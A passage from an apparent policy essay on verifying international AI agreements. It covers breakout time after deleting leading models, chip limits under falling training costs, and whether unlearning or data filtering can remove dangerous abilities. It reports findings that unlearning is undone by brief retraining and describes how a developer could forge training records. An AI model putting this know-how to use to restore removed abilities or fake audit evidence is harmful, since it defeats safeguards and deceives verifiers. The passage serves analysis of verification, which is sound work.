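The author accepts that destroying the leading models cannot set anyone back further than the best open model. The author expects AI that improves itself within one to two years at the current pace, and puts open models six to eight months behind the leading ones. At the midpoints of these ranges, a team starting from an open model would need 18 + 7 = 25 months, which barely meets the two-year minimum. If open models are only four months behind, as Epoch estimates, the team would need 22 months, which falls short. Deletion adds only the four to eight months by which open models lag, and any further delay for a cheat with fewer chips than a leading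 company comes from the limit on chips.

Falling training costs also shorten the breakout time after it has been set. Imagine that negotiators limit chips so strictly that a forbidden training run would take three years with the methods available on the day they sign. If the computation needed falls threefold a year, a cheat that waits a year can finish the run in one more, two years after signing. At 16-fold a year, it could wait nine months, by which time the run would need an eighth of the computation:

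36 months ÷ 16^0.75 = 36 ÷ 8 = 4.5 months

The run would finish after 13.5 months. A three-year breakout time would really be two years, or a little over one. A ban on research would help, but even if it cut the yearly improvement to 1.5-fold, a run that would take three years if started on the day of signing would take less than one year if started 2.7 years later.

The author proposes to keep adjusting the limit. If a leaked method made training 20 percent more efficient, for instance, states might destroy their strongest permitted model and fall back to the previous one. But each step down would require another deletion that nobody could verify. Taking about 17 percent of the permitted chips out of use would offset the same gain (1 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 0.83), and inspectors can count chips. These cuts would become painful if efficiency kept rising quickly. If it tripled every year, states would have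 to give up two-thirds of their remaining chips each year.

A hidden copy is the most serious problem. A state that secretly kept GPT-6 would start from that model, whatever the agreement assumed. Negotiators would be safer if they set the limit on chips as though everyone had kept their strongest model, and treated any deletion as extra protection. Deletion would still prevent states from using the model openly to speed up research, as long as inspectors kept checking what declared chips were running.

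Breakout time also means little for an ability that a kept model already has, because its owner only needs to load the weights.

### Removing one ability and keeping the model

A developer may offer to give up only the dangerous part of a model. It might remove information about making pathogens, for example, and go on selling the rest. This is easier to agree to than deleting the whole model because the developer loses far less, but it is also much easier to reverse.

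Unlearning trains a finished model to lose certain knowledge. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that the best methods have consistently failed within dozens of steps of further training aimed at undoing them, where a step is one small adjustment of the model's weights. Researchers who propose new defences often claim that these resist training on thousands of examples or more, but when other teams attacked the defences, the strongest held for only several hundred steps. Those that survive longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

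In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Deeb and Roger tested whether unlearning removes knowledge or only hides it. They applied unlearning to a set of facts, retrained the models on some of those facts, and tested them on others that they could not have inferred from the first group. The models recovered 88 percent of their original accuracy. The retraining had not taught them those answers, so most of the knowledge must still have been in the weights.

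Developers can instead filter dangerous material out of the data before training, so that the model never learns it. Casper and colleagues find this more durable, with some filtered models resisting thousands of steps of retraining. Filtering seems to work best when developers leave out a whole scientific field, and less well for general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with harmful requests. One multi-stage filter needed less than 1 percent of the computing power used for training, but it also removed many harmless documents.

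Casper and colleagues point out that thousands of training steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Finding suitable training material could be a bigger obstacle, though nobody knows how much bigger. A model can also use information that was filtered out of its training data if someone supplies it later. In one experiment, a model trained without material on biological threats answered questions about them effectively when researchers gave it a text containing the answers.

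These methods can protect the public from a model that stays on the developer's servers, because customers cannot retrain it freely. They do little to constrain the developer, which has the weights and can restore the ability at any time. The developer may also have kept a copy from before the unlearning, so it would still have to be proved that no such copy remains.

A verifier can measure how reversible the removal is. Trusted testers try to restore the ability and report how much effort it took, rather than asking the model dangerous questions and recording that it fails. This gives a breakout time for that one ability, but only as an upper limit, because a more skilled team might succeed sooner. Casper and colleagues say that no standard set of such tests exists. They knew of only one leading open model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported tests of this kind before release.

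### Why the weights do not show what a model never saw

A developer that filtered its training data may want to prove it by handing over the finished weights. Thudi and colleagues argued in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2022) that weights alone cannot prove this, because training with and without a given piece of data can produce the same model.

Training adjusts a model's weights using small batches of examples, and each adjustment is the average of the changes that the examples in the batch would make individually. Suppose two examples would move a weight by 2 and 6. Their average is 4, but two other examples that would move it by 3 and 5 give the same average. Someone who sees that the weight moved by 4 cannot tell which pair the developer used. A real model has billions of weights, so exact matches are much harder to find, but Thudi and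 colleagues found batches that came very close. A dishonest developer could use such batches to write a false training record that lists harmless batches in place of the forbidden ones.

Baluta and colleagues replied in *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) that a very close match is not enough, because small errors grow as training continues. They proved that, at the points they examined, no other batch would have produced exactly the same adjustment. A verifier that demands an exact match could therefore catch this kind of forgery. But the proof would come from training records, not the finished weights, so the verifier would need the saved intermediate versions of the model and the data for each step.

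A developer that expects to make such a claim must keep those records from the first day of training and let someone register fingerprints of them before it has a reason to alter them. Even then, the records cover only past training. The developer still has the model and could train it on the missing material the day after the inspectors leave.
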